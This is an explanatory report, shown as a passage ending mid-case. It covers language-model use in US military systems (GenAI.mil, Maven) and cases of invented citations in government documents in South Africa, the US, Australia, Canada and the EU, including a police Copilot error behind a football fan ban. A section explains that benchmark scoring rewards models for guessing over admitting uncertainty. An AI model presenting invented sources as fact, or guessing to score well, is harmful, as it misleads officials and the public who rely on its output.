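# Harm from Language Models in Government and Military Use

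## What governments and armed forces use language models for

Governments and armed forces use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to write documents, summarize information, sort cases and suggest what to do next. Much of this is office work, but some of it informs decisions about who receives public money or what a missile hits, where an error in the text can harm people. The extent of use is clearest in the US military, which publishes user counts and demonstrations of its software.

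### What a language model is

A large language model (a "language model" for short) is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, it predicts the next word or word fragment in web pages, books and computer code, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, to make later predictions more accurate. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training on examples of good answers turns the model into a chatbot, and many models can now read images as well.

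No step in that loop checks the sentence against the facts. The most likely continuation of "The capital of France is" happens to be true, but the most likely continuation of "as a 2019 study in the" is the name of a plausible journal, whether or not the study exists. Choosing each continuation also usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce different answers. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, ran into this when they asked Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant then running on an OpenAI model, about military uses for such software. When they repeated a conversation on another day, the list of suggestions changed for no apparent reason, and they considered this inconsistency a major concern for any military application.

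Image recognition is an older technology than language models, though press reports call both "AI". An image-recognition model takes in pixels and returns labels, such as "truck" or "building". Developers often train it for one task on a narrow collection of pictures. The Pentagon's best-known AI programme, Project Maven, started with image recognition in 2017. According to Lawfare, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel behind it, wanted software that could process drone video. The US military had far more footage than people to watch it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery.

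Language models were added to Maven later and do different work from the AI it already used. When something goes wrong, as in the strike on a school in Minab during the Iran war, readers cannot tell from the word "AI" alone which technology is suspected, or whether either one failed.

### Four uses

The most common use is probably drafting. In June 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) described officials drafting these reports on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal chatbot service. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that 90 percent of the language in certain defence contracts is standard. His department is exploring pilot programmes in which AI drafts and concludes contracts or gives legal advice, with people still in the process.

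Summarising is the use that best suits language models. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reports that OpenAI expects service members to use ChatGPT to summarise and analyse policy and guidance documents, as well as for work on procurement papers and compliance checklists. Johansson and Riihonen asked Copilot to summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report in several lengths and formats, and the summaries kept the essential points each time. Their test was small and informal, and it does not show how often a summary leaves out something important when nobody is checking for omissions.

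Classifying means attaching a label to each item in a set, such as fund or cut, urgent or routine, release or withhold. An official might give a model a thousand grant descriptions and ask whether each one conflicts with a new policy. Militaries do similar sorting when they share intelligence, because they have to determine which products an ally may see. Maven contains a portal that tracks disclosure rules, processes requests and sends out releasable material. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, a language model powers the portal's policy library, but that does not establish that the model itself labels material as releasable.

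Armed forces also use decision-support systems, in which software gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions while a person formally decides. The leading military example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir, a data-analysis company, built for the Pentagon out of the earlier drone-video project. It puts many kinds of data on one map. In a targeting scenario described by CSIS, a vision model finds an object in live video and draws a yellow box around it. The user selects the object, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, so the user can compare time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

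None of those steps needs a language model. According to Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the US agency for satellite intelligence, language models help interpret an adversary's intent, draw up possible courses of action, and find patterns across thousands of the vision models' detections. In a demonstration of planned features that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst types a question about the battlefield and receives information and proposed plans in reply. Batir's later description matches the demonstration, so soldiers probably now have something similar.

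### The spread of the chatbots

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini that the Pentagon had cleared for sensitive but unclassified material. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce that he expected everyone to log in and that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (quoted in Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). By the start of September 2026, GenAI.mil also offered ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, Fortune).

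Use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, grew fast. It had 80,000 users at launch, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). Two months later it had passed one million unique users, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, published by the Department of War (an older name that the Pentagon now uses for itself). In April, DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.2 million users and noted that the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force had all made GenAI.mil their preferred system. In the summer, Stanley put the number at 1.7 million, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published on 24 September, gives the latest figure, which again comes from a senior official.

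These figures do not all measure the same thing. Constantin describes the June figure of 1.5 million as "daily" users. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) attributes the same number to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, without the word "daily". Later that month, the Department of War wrote that over 1.6 million staff "have used" the service, which counts everyone who has ever logged in, so "daily" is very probably a mistake. The three million users in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) appear to be the people who have access.

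The department also reported "tens of millions" of prompts (typed requests) in the first six months. Even the top of that range comes to only about sixty prompts for each of the 1.6 million users. Many had joined late, and some surely typed far more than others, but the average user in June was still an occasional user. Two million users in a single week, or two thirds of the workforce, would be a real change. But that count would reflect obedience as well as usefulness, because Hegseth had instructed people to log in.

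Staff have also begun to build agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with less supervision. The Department of War claimed in June to have hundreds of thousands. Edwards, citing Stanley in July, reports more than 100,000 custom agents, so either the counts use different definitions or one of them is imprecise.

BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the contracts behind the service, which the Pentagon awarded to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, are worth up to $800 million in total. Civilian administrations use comparable assistants, such as Microsoft Copilot, for office work.

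### Commercial models inside Maven

Maven runs on classified networks, so for some time it had only one supplier of language models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on such networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Claude then supplied Maven's language-model functions. According to press reports cited by CSIS, Claude was used through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. In the first 24 hours of that war, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. That figure is for the whole platform, including its vision models and data links, and nobody has published how much Claude contributed.

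In 2026 the Pentagon demanded contract terms that would allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused, to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A California court struck down one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other at the end of September. Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling, and as of mid-November contractors that rely on its models remained exposed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of their models, if any, would enter Maven. This is a practical problem for anyone investigating a later incident, because "the language model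 in Maven" may mean different products in different months.

The Maven platform is gaining users and uses. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS infers that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, but this relies on Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. Every US combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field, uses it. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, according to a memo reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system combined. Stanley told a conference in September that the platform was expanding into logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets, Defense One reports. NATO's operational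 command also uses it, and Poland signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million in November, according to a press summary in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

### What users hope to gain

The argument for adoption is that it saves time. Cukor said that before Maven, analysts spent 97 percent of their effort collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. These figures are his recollection, but the complaint is plausible because analysts had to carry printouts between terminals that could not exchange data.

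The most concrete evidence comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes compared the corps's targeting cell, which used Maven, with the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The newer cell matched the older one's performance with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in 2003. Some of that hundredfold reduction may reflect the difference between an exercise and a war, or twenty years of other improvements in computers and communications, but these probably don't explain all of it. The comparison is evidence for Maven as a whole, and only weak evidence for the language models in it. The only figure that isolates their effect comes from an unnamed official at the satellite-intelligence agency, who told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting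 five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

The evidence is thinner for office work. The Department of War states that GenAI.mil has cut "many tasks from months to days". According to BGR, some users told reporters that the service wrote good memos, slides and award citations, while others doubted that it could do much more or that it improved on the military chatbots it replaced. A fair test would have similar staff do the same tasks with and without the model, and would count the time they spend on corrections. Neither the Scarlet Dragon comparison nor the department's claim is based on such a test. The time savings are plausible, particularly for boilerplate, but their size is unknown.

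### Four kinds of failure

An officer who has to write a report for Congress on missile stocks might give a chatbot a spreadsheet and a folder of contracts and ask it to draft the report. The draft could cite an audit that never took place. This error is called a hallucination, meaning output that presents false or unsourced information as fact.

The draft also contains a stock figure that is three months out of date, because the model copied it accurately from a spreadsheet that is equally old. This is a source-data error, a mistake already present in the records, and even a perfect model would repeat it. Next, the officer asks for a list of all contracts that concern missiles, and the model files one for guidance parts under "office electronics". This is a wrong classification. The contract is real and its record is accurate, but the model put it in the wrong category. An image-recognition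 model makes the same kind of error when it labels a bus as a military truck.

The last failure is that the officer signs the report without opening the audit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to stop looking for what it missed. It can cause harm even when every line of the output is correct. If the draft lists four real shortages but omits a fifth, and the officer never looks for it, the report misleads Congress.

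A remedy for one of these errors can leave another untouched or make it worse. When the Department of War launched GenAI.mil, it promised that the Gemini service "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", because the software first retrieves relevant documents and Google search results and then bases its answer on them. This helps, since a model given the right document is less likely to invent one. But it also makes the answer depend on whatever the search returns. Some service members complained to reporters that stored search results could corrupt the output, which would be a source-data error.

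Verifying an output means checking it against a source that does not depend on the model, such as the audit office's own register or a phone call to the depot. Having three chatbots side by side, which Lopez sees as a "first, second and third opinion", does not provide such a source. If Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all read the same outdated spreadsheet, they will all repeat its errors.

Even an error that everyone missed may not have affected the outcome. Congress might have approved the same amount of money if it had seen the correct stock figure. An error's causal contribution is the part it played in the outcome, and the way to test it is to ask what would have happened without the error.

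## Invented sources in policy documents

Since May 2025, journalists and academics have found references to non-existent studies in official or government-commissioned documents in the United States, Australia, Canada, South Africa and the European Union. These are among the easiest language-model errors to document, because anyone can check whether an article exists, but establishing whether an invented source changed a policy is much harder.

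### Why a model invents a reference

References follow a rigid pattern of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers. Training text contains millions of them, so a model learns the pattern very well. If an official asks for sources on AI regulation in Africa, the model might generate a surname common in the field, then a recent year, a title containing "governance" and "Africa", and a journal that publishes such work. The reference looks plausible even if no such article exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises an early study in which Walters and Wilder found that fabricated references often joined real authors' names to fictitious titles.

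The pattern explains why an invented reference looks right, but not why the model fails to produce a real one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to facts that follow no pattern. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, which is close to asking for a reference, and none gave the right title or year.

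Kalai and colleagues build on an estimate by Alan Turing to predict how often such errors should occur. For example, a birdwatcher might log 100 sightings, 20 of them of species that appear in the log only once. Turing's estimate puts the chance that the next bird belongs to an unlogged species at 20 percent, because many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen. Similarly, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, many other birthdays probably never appear there. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that has just finished its first stage of training to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

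Their theorem gives the precise version. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, m is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, m is 364, and if N is ten billion, the two middle terms together subtract less than one percentage point. If s is 20 percent and δ is zero, the error rate is therefore still above 19 percent.

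The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 percent of those days. The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with systematically skewed probabilities could improve its training score by rescaling them. The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable, because a model can have a large δ. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never invent anything, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly.

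Kalai and Santosh Vempala had published an earlier form of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which opens with the problem of invented article titles. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the earlier bound guarantees nothing for a large enough training corpus unless one adds a further assumption. Published articles are also not quite like birthdays, because a famous article appears in thousands of bibliographies. The argument is about facts that appear only once, so it predicts trouble with obscure sources but gives no reason for a model to get famous ones wrong.

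*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a study in which Mugaanyi and colleagues checked 3,451 citations from four models. When the prompt concerned lower-income countries, more than 80 percent of the citations were false. An official who asks a chatbot for research on a small country's health service or labour law is therefore probably asking for the kind of reference that models get wrong most often.

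After the first stage, developers train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. But they also compare models on tests that mostly give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. The researchers propose that tests state a confidence threshold and base the penalty for errors on it. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so answering would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeded 90 percent.

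This part of the explanation is plausible but less well established than the theorem. It shows which behaviour the scoring rewards, but does not measure how many of a finished chatbot's inventions come from that reward.

### What web search changes

A model with web search can copy a reference instead of reconstructing one, which should help most with obscure sources. But the model still generates the copy piece by piece, and *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that it may corrupt the details even when it is connected to a bibliographic database. The model also still has an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis covers models with search.

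The most recent measurements, from early 2026, show that the problem persists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models fabricated between 3 and 13 percent of web addresses, even though they had real search results to work from. *GhostCite* (2026) checked whole citations from 13 models and found that the share of invalid ones ranged from 14 percent for DeepSeek to 95 percent for Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent. Online search made no consistent difference. The two results are compatible because a web address is only one part of a citation.

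Walters and Wilder had earlier found that 55 percent of citations from GPT-3.5 and 18 percent of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. The tasks and the definitions of a false citation differ between the studies, so DeepSeek's 14 percent doesn't show that little has improved since. The leading models of autumn 2026 came out after both 2026 studies, so neither gives a rate for them. Those models may well do better, but the rates in *GhostCite* vary so widely that an official who doesn't know which model a colleague used can't assume a low rate.

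### Three roles for a false source

Officials sometimes add a reference list after they finish writing a policy document. False sources in such a list did not shape the policy, and deleting them does not change its provisions. They do damage the document's credibility and waste the time of anyone who tries to find the studies.

Officials can also cite a source to justify a measure they chose for other reasons. The source may still have helped to persuade a cabinet, a parliament or the public to accept the measure. The most serious possibility is that the drafters adopted a measure because of what the supposed study had found, and would have written a different policy without it.

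Dated drafts would usually show which of these happened, as would a provision whose only support is an invented study. But governments rarely publish their drafts, so outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the body of the text cites the source at all.

A claim that someone used a language model also needs separate evidence, because people made up and misremembered references long before chatbots existed. However, when one list contains several fictitious titles, a chatbot is now the most likely explanation.

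### South Africa

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy for public comment. The Cabinet had approved it on 25 March and again on 1 April, according to explain.co.za (2026). On 24 April the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references were fictitious. Two days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes this as the first formal withdrawal of an official document over AI hallucinations.

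The list may contain more than six false references. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had publicly confirmed the others were genuine, and argued that this also cast doubt on the analysis behind the policy. A list of 67 references compiled entirely by the best model in *GhostCite* would contain nine or ten false ones. The count of six could be lower because officials mixed a model's references with real ones, or because News24 missed some. With so few false entries, someone who checked a handful at random could easily have found none of them.

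Malatsi inferred the use of AI, calling unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" in his withdrawal statement, which Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* reprints. By mid-June the department had suspended two officials and was still investigating, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

The invented studies probably did not shape the main lines of the draft. Fasken, a law firm, notes that the draft built on a policy framework the government issued in 2024, and it expected the next version to keep the same general direction. If that is right, the drafters had settled the approach before anyone compiled the reference list. Individual provisions could still rest on a false source, and The Next Web's doubt about the analysis is fair until someone checks them one by one. On the published evidence, the references most likely served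 as justification. They gave the Cabinet and the public the impression that the draft rested on a body of research, but part of that research did not exist.

The clearest harm came from withdrawing the policy. In June the department planned to submit a revised policy to the Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, ITWeb reports. By September the schedule had slipped, and Malatsi now intends to put the new draft before the Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March 2027, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its title from the minister's explanation. The false references have thus delayed the policy by most of a year, though they may not have affected its substance, and the harm from that delay depends on how good the policy would have been.

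The second South African case involves far more references. The Department of Home Affairs had recently obtained Cabinet approval for a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection. News24 found that 102 of its 148 references were unverifiable. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) calls all 102 "completely fake", which is an overstatement. *A for artificial* (Mokwena, 2026) reports that News24 found fictitious titles and untraceable reports, but also real titles with the wrong authors or dates.

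Language models typically produce this mixture of invented and corrupted citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a study by Ansari of 100 fabricated citations in papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were complete inventions and 27 had some details corrupted. In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the Department of Home Affairs refers to "apparent" AI hallucinations, so the use of a model is again an inference, though the department accepts it. The department did not name the tool or the person who used it.

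The department argues that the false sources had no effect on the policy. Its initial internal review concluded that someone had generated the list and attached it "after the fact", because the body of the white paper does not cite the references. The department withdrew the list but kept the white paper, arguing that the policy came out of work across departments and public consultation. Some evidence supports this defence. Readers can check whether the text cites the list, and UCT Libraries' *Draft Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection* (2025) records that a draft was open for public comment in December 2025, so the main proposals were public months before the scandal.

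The Next Web's objection to the AI policy also applies here, and it is stronger because 69 percent of the list is unverifiable. If the references were added last, it is unclear what evidence the drafters used. A government can learn what people want through consultation, but it still needs research on an immigration rule's likely effects. The department's claim also leaves unclear whether the list was in place when the Cabinet approved the white paper. If it was, ministers saw 148 apparent sources behind the reforms, and the list served as justification whatever its author intended.

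The department was also reviewing its own conduct. One of the two officials it suspended had taken part in the drafting, and its statement does not rule out that a model also helped write the text. It asked a law firm to review every policy document since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT became public, which suggests it was not sure the problem was limited to one reference list. Still, the narrow claim that these references did not determine the policy is probably true. Comparing the December draft with the final version would provide better evidence than the department's assurance.

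### Health and welfare reports

In May 2025 the Trump administration released its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health. It cited studies that do not exist and attributed others to the wrong authors or journals. According to iAfrica, The Washington Post found the string "oaicite", which many people treat as a sign of ChatGPT, in some of the references' web addresses. This makes it very likely that someone pasted references from ChatGPT, but it does not show that a model wrote the rest of the report.

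The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues". A formatting fault can garble the details of a real study, but it can't explain references to studies that don't exist. The administration published a revised version a few hours after her remarks, which was enough time to replace references but hardly enough to reconsider the conclusions they supported. The references therefore probably served to justify conclusions that the report would have reached without them. Readers who trusted the report were still misinformed about the strength of its evidence.

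Australia's employment department commissioned a report on the welfare system from the consulting firm Deloitte. A researcher named Rudge found up to 20 errors in it, according to Newser's *Australia Paid Deloitte $290K for a Report. There's an AI Issue*. The first he noticed was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at Sydney University, that she had not written. Deloitte admitted to the government in September 2025 that generative AI had caused errors in the footnotes and reference list. The revised report disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's models, and removed quotations attributed to a federal judge.

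Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, gives $290,000 as the price of the whole report, while iAfrica gives it as the refund on a price of $440,000. iAfrica has very probably mixed up US and Australian dollars, since 440,000 Australian dollars were worth about 290,000 US dollars at the time.

The words attributed to the judge make this more serious than a bad reference list, because a quotation is normally used to justify a particular point about the law. A government also buys such a report to act on it, so an invented source can influence a decision even if no official has used a chatbot. No published evidence shows that the department changed a welfare rule because of one of these errors.

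A similar case followed in Canada, where Deloitte had produced a 526-page healthcare report for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, at a cost of $1.2 million according to iAfrica. In November 2025 a news outlet, The Independent, reported that it contained false citations, and Deloitte corrected them and reissued it. iAfrica attributes the errors to generative AI but does not explain how this was established, so the case counts as reported rather than confirmed. It is also unclear whether the conclusions relied on the false citations. Deloitte's ability to reissue the report with new ones suggests that the citations were added to justify conclusions already reached, or that the list was compiled late, but a firm in its position would have a strong incentive to keep its conclusions even if they had relied on the false sources.

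The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained AI-hallucinated sources. Researchers at a German university of applied sciences found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were wrong, iAfrica reports. That is about 5 percent, a much lower rate than in the Home Affairs list. But readers rely on threat reports to learn which dangers are real, and a security team may use a footnote to decide whether to act on a warning.

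### Submissions to Australian parliaments

Governments also receive documents with invented sources from outside. Australian parliamentary committees invite citizens, companies and experts to submit written evidence on the laws and problems they are examining. In 2026, Guardian Australia found at least 39 submissions with apparently hallucinated references, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *Il Parlamento australiano è invaso da studi inventati dall'IA* (2026).

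The journalists wrote a program that extracted the references from every submission to the current parliament and compared them with several academic databases. They then manually checked the submissions with a high share of unmatched references. The manual step matters because a real source, such as a report by a small charity, may not appear in any of the databases.

The figure of 39 is a minimum. The program could not detect AI-written text that had no references, and a submission with one invented study among many real ones could fall below the threshold for a manual check. The figure also does not show what share of all submissions has the problem. More than 100 submissions contained tags that ChatGPT adds to its links. These tags are good evidence that someone used ChatGPT for research, but the links may lead to real and relevant pages.

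Some of the people responsible admitted using AI. A submission by Drilldown Reports to an inquiry on family violence and suicide attributed a non-existent paper to Divna Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and misrepresented her team's findings. Drilldown Reports told the Guardian that it had used AI in its research, and that it had noticed the errors but missed the deadline to correct them. Many others the journalists contacted said they had not known AI could make such errors, or had known but failed to notice them. In the remaining cases, AI use is inferred from the false references.

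Such submissions cite sources to persuade, and the risk is that a committee then relies on them. AGI reports that some of this material reached the committees' own reports. That is still some way short of a recommendation, let alone a law, based on a study nobody conducted. Christian Downie, a professor at the Australian National University, warned that parliamentarians could end up making decisions on such evidence. In *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026), he had already described AI-made content in some of the submissions to a Senate inquiry on climate misinformation.

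Two older episodes show that invented material can do harm without changing policy. According to Information Age, a group of Australian academics apologised to the Senate in 2023 for false allegations against large consulting firms. One of the academics had used Google's Bard chatbot for research, and it had invented the allegations. In 2025 a South Australian politician named Pangallo gave a parliamentary committee a list of papers on an algal bloom. According to a political opponent's speech recorded by the Parliament of South Australia (2025), government scientists then searched extensively for papers that did not exist, and Pangallo later admitted to compiling the list with AI. If this account is accurate, the scientists spent time looking for invented papers when they were supposed to be studying the bloom.

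Publishing an invented source can also make it harder to expose. A web search for a non-existent paper used to return nothing useful, which was a warning. Now Google's AI summary sometimes describes the paper as if it were real, as it did with the paper Drilldown Reports attributed to Haslam. AGI reports that in some cases both Google's summary and ChatGPT cited the parliamentary submission that contained the false reference as their source. An official who checks a reference this way can be led back to the original error on a parliament's website.

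## When a model's error changes an official decision

Most of the invented references in policy documents probably supported conclusions that officials had already reached. Language models have also made errors in work more closely tied to decisions about particular people or organizations, such as which football supporters may attend a match or which charities keep their grants. Sometimes the dates alone show that an error could not have changed the decision, though press coverage tends to assume that embarrassing errors did.

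### A test for causal contribution

Judging how much an error contributed to a decision requires comparing the actual outcome with the likely outcome without the error. If a ban had a 90 percent chance of going ahead without a false claim and a 95 percent chance with it, the claim added five percentage points, and the ban would most likely have happened anyway. Nobody can measure such percentages for a real decision, but the comparison helps identify relevant evidence, such as dated drafts, the state of opinion before the error appeared, and what officials did after they learned of the error.

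Four questions break the problem into steps:

1. Was there an error, and did a language model make it?
2. Did the error reach the people who decided?
3. Did they rely on it?
4. Would they have decided differently without it?

The inquiry normally ends at the first "no," because nobody can rely on a claim they never saw. After a "yes," the remaining steps still need to be checked.

Asking whether the decision would have changed without the model's error can mislead when the decision rests on several errors. If eight false statements support a ban and any five would have been enough, removing one would not change the decision. Each error then looks harmless by itself, even though removing all eight might have prevented the ban. The question is therefore worth asking both about the model's error alone and about all the errors together.

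### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, advised against giving tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The Home Secretary, Mahmood, later told Parliament that the council made the decision on the group's advice, and that the group acted on a recommendation by West Midlands Police.

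The police told the group in a report that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. In a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary wrote that a police interviewee had traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination" (Cooke, 2026). The chief constable, Craig Guildford, then confirmed in writing to Parliament that the error came from Copilot.

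The invented match cannot have caused the group's original advice, because the group gave that advice on 16 October and the match appeared in a report for a further meeting on 24 October. The group's chair had asked for this report after heavy public criticism, and wanted to use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The match could therefore have influenced only the decision whether to keep the ban. Even then, the fact that a club once played in London would be little evidence of how its supporters behave.

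A less famous set of errors is more likely to have affected the decision. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, draws on confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about an earlier match also came from Copilot. That match, between Ajax and Maccabi in Amsterdam in November 2024, had led to serious disorder. According to the committee, a police commander's letter of 10 October, six days before the group decided, already contained some of the AI-sourced material. In the letter, the commander claimed that people had been thrown into the river and that the violence was "well organised and targeted towards Muslim communities". In a review, the national football policing unit called the force's assessment of Amsterdam the "tipping point" for the ban.

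Because the evidence is confidential, outsiders cannot tell which sentences came from Copilot and which from officers. Cooke found that the police briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, though he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

Other evidence suggests that the police would have recommended it without Copilot. They had first planned to accommodate the away supporters, but changed their position after a video call with Dutch commanders on 1 October and after reading official Dutch reports. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so nobody can establish exactly what the Dutch told him. The force also had real grounds for concern, because it had received high-confidence intelligence of local tension, including a call for people to "arm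 themselves" before the match.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the West Midlands report of 24 October and linked only the invented match to AI. The report said that 5,000 Dutch police had been deployed in Amsterdam, but the Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. They had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. The report also said that Maccabi supporters had thrown innocent people into the river. According to the Dutch police, one Maccabi supporter went into a canal, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in.

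Most of these errors made the visiting supporters look more dangerous than the evidence showed. Cooke attributed the pattern to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief. He found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation. A chatbot can reinforce confirmation bias, particularly if an officer asks it a leading question, but the published evidence does not include the prompts.

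The ban would therefore very probably have happened without Copilot, but it is much less certain that it would have happened if the group had been given an accurate account of events in Amsterdam. Cooke concluded that the force argued so emphatically that the group had little option but to agree. The Home Affairs Committee also blamed the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. The committee could not rule out political influence, because councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the group.

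The force then gave Parliament wrong information about the source. On 1 December Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said "We do not use AI", as quoted in Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, and blamed a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January. The committee accepted that he had not deliberately misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot. But others in the force had disclosed the AI use internally by 6 January, and the committee criticised him for not asking harder questions after its first session. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

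The police watchdog, the IOPC, opened an investigation in January. In its August update (IOPC, 2026), it named only Guildford and identified the others under investigation by role. A senior officer, a staff member and Guildford are being investigated for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. These are allegations, and disciplinary proceedings may not follow. The IOPC states that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban" the supporters. Given the dates in Cooke, this can only refer to the decision to keep the ban.

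### Invented studies in grant rules

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs a grant programme to reduce teenage pregnancy. On 23 June 2026 it published notices requiring new applicants to teach abstinence and "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later it cancelled nearly all the existing grants. More than 50 programmes lost their funding, according to Langreo (2026) in *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*. Common Dreams reports that they lost about $67 million in total.

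Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued in Hennepin County v. HHS. They filed a declaration about seven articles that the notices cited. Two appeared to be invented, and three more were not in the journals named, though articles with similar titles existed elsewhere. Judge Christopher Cooper quoted this count in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) and called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

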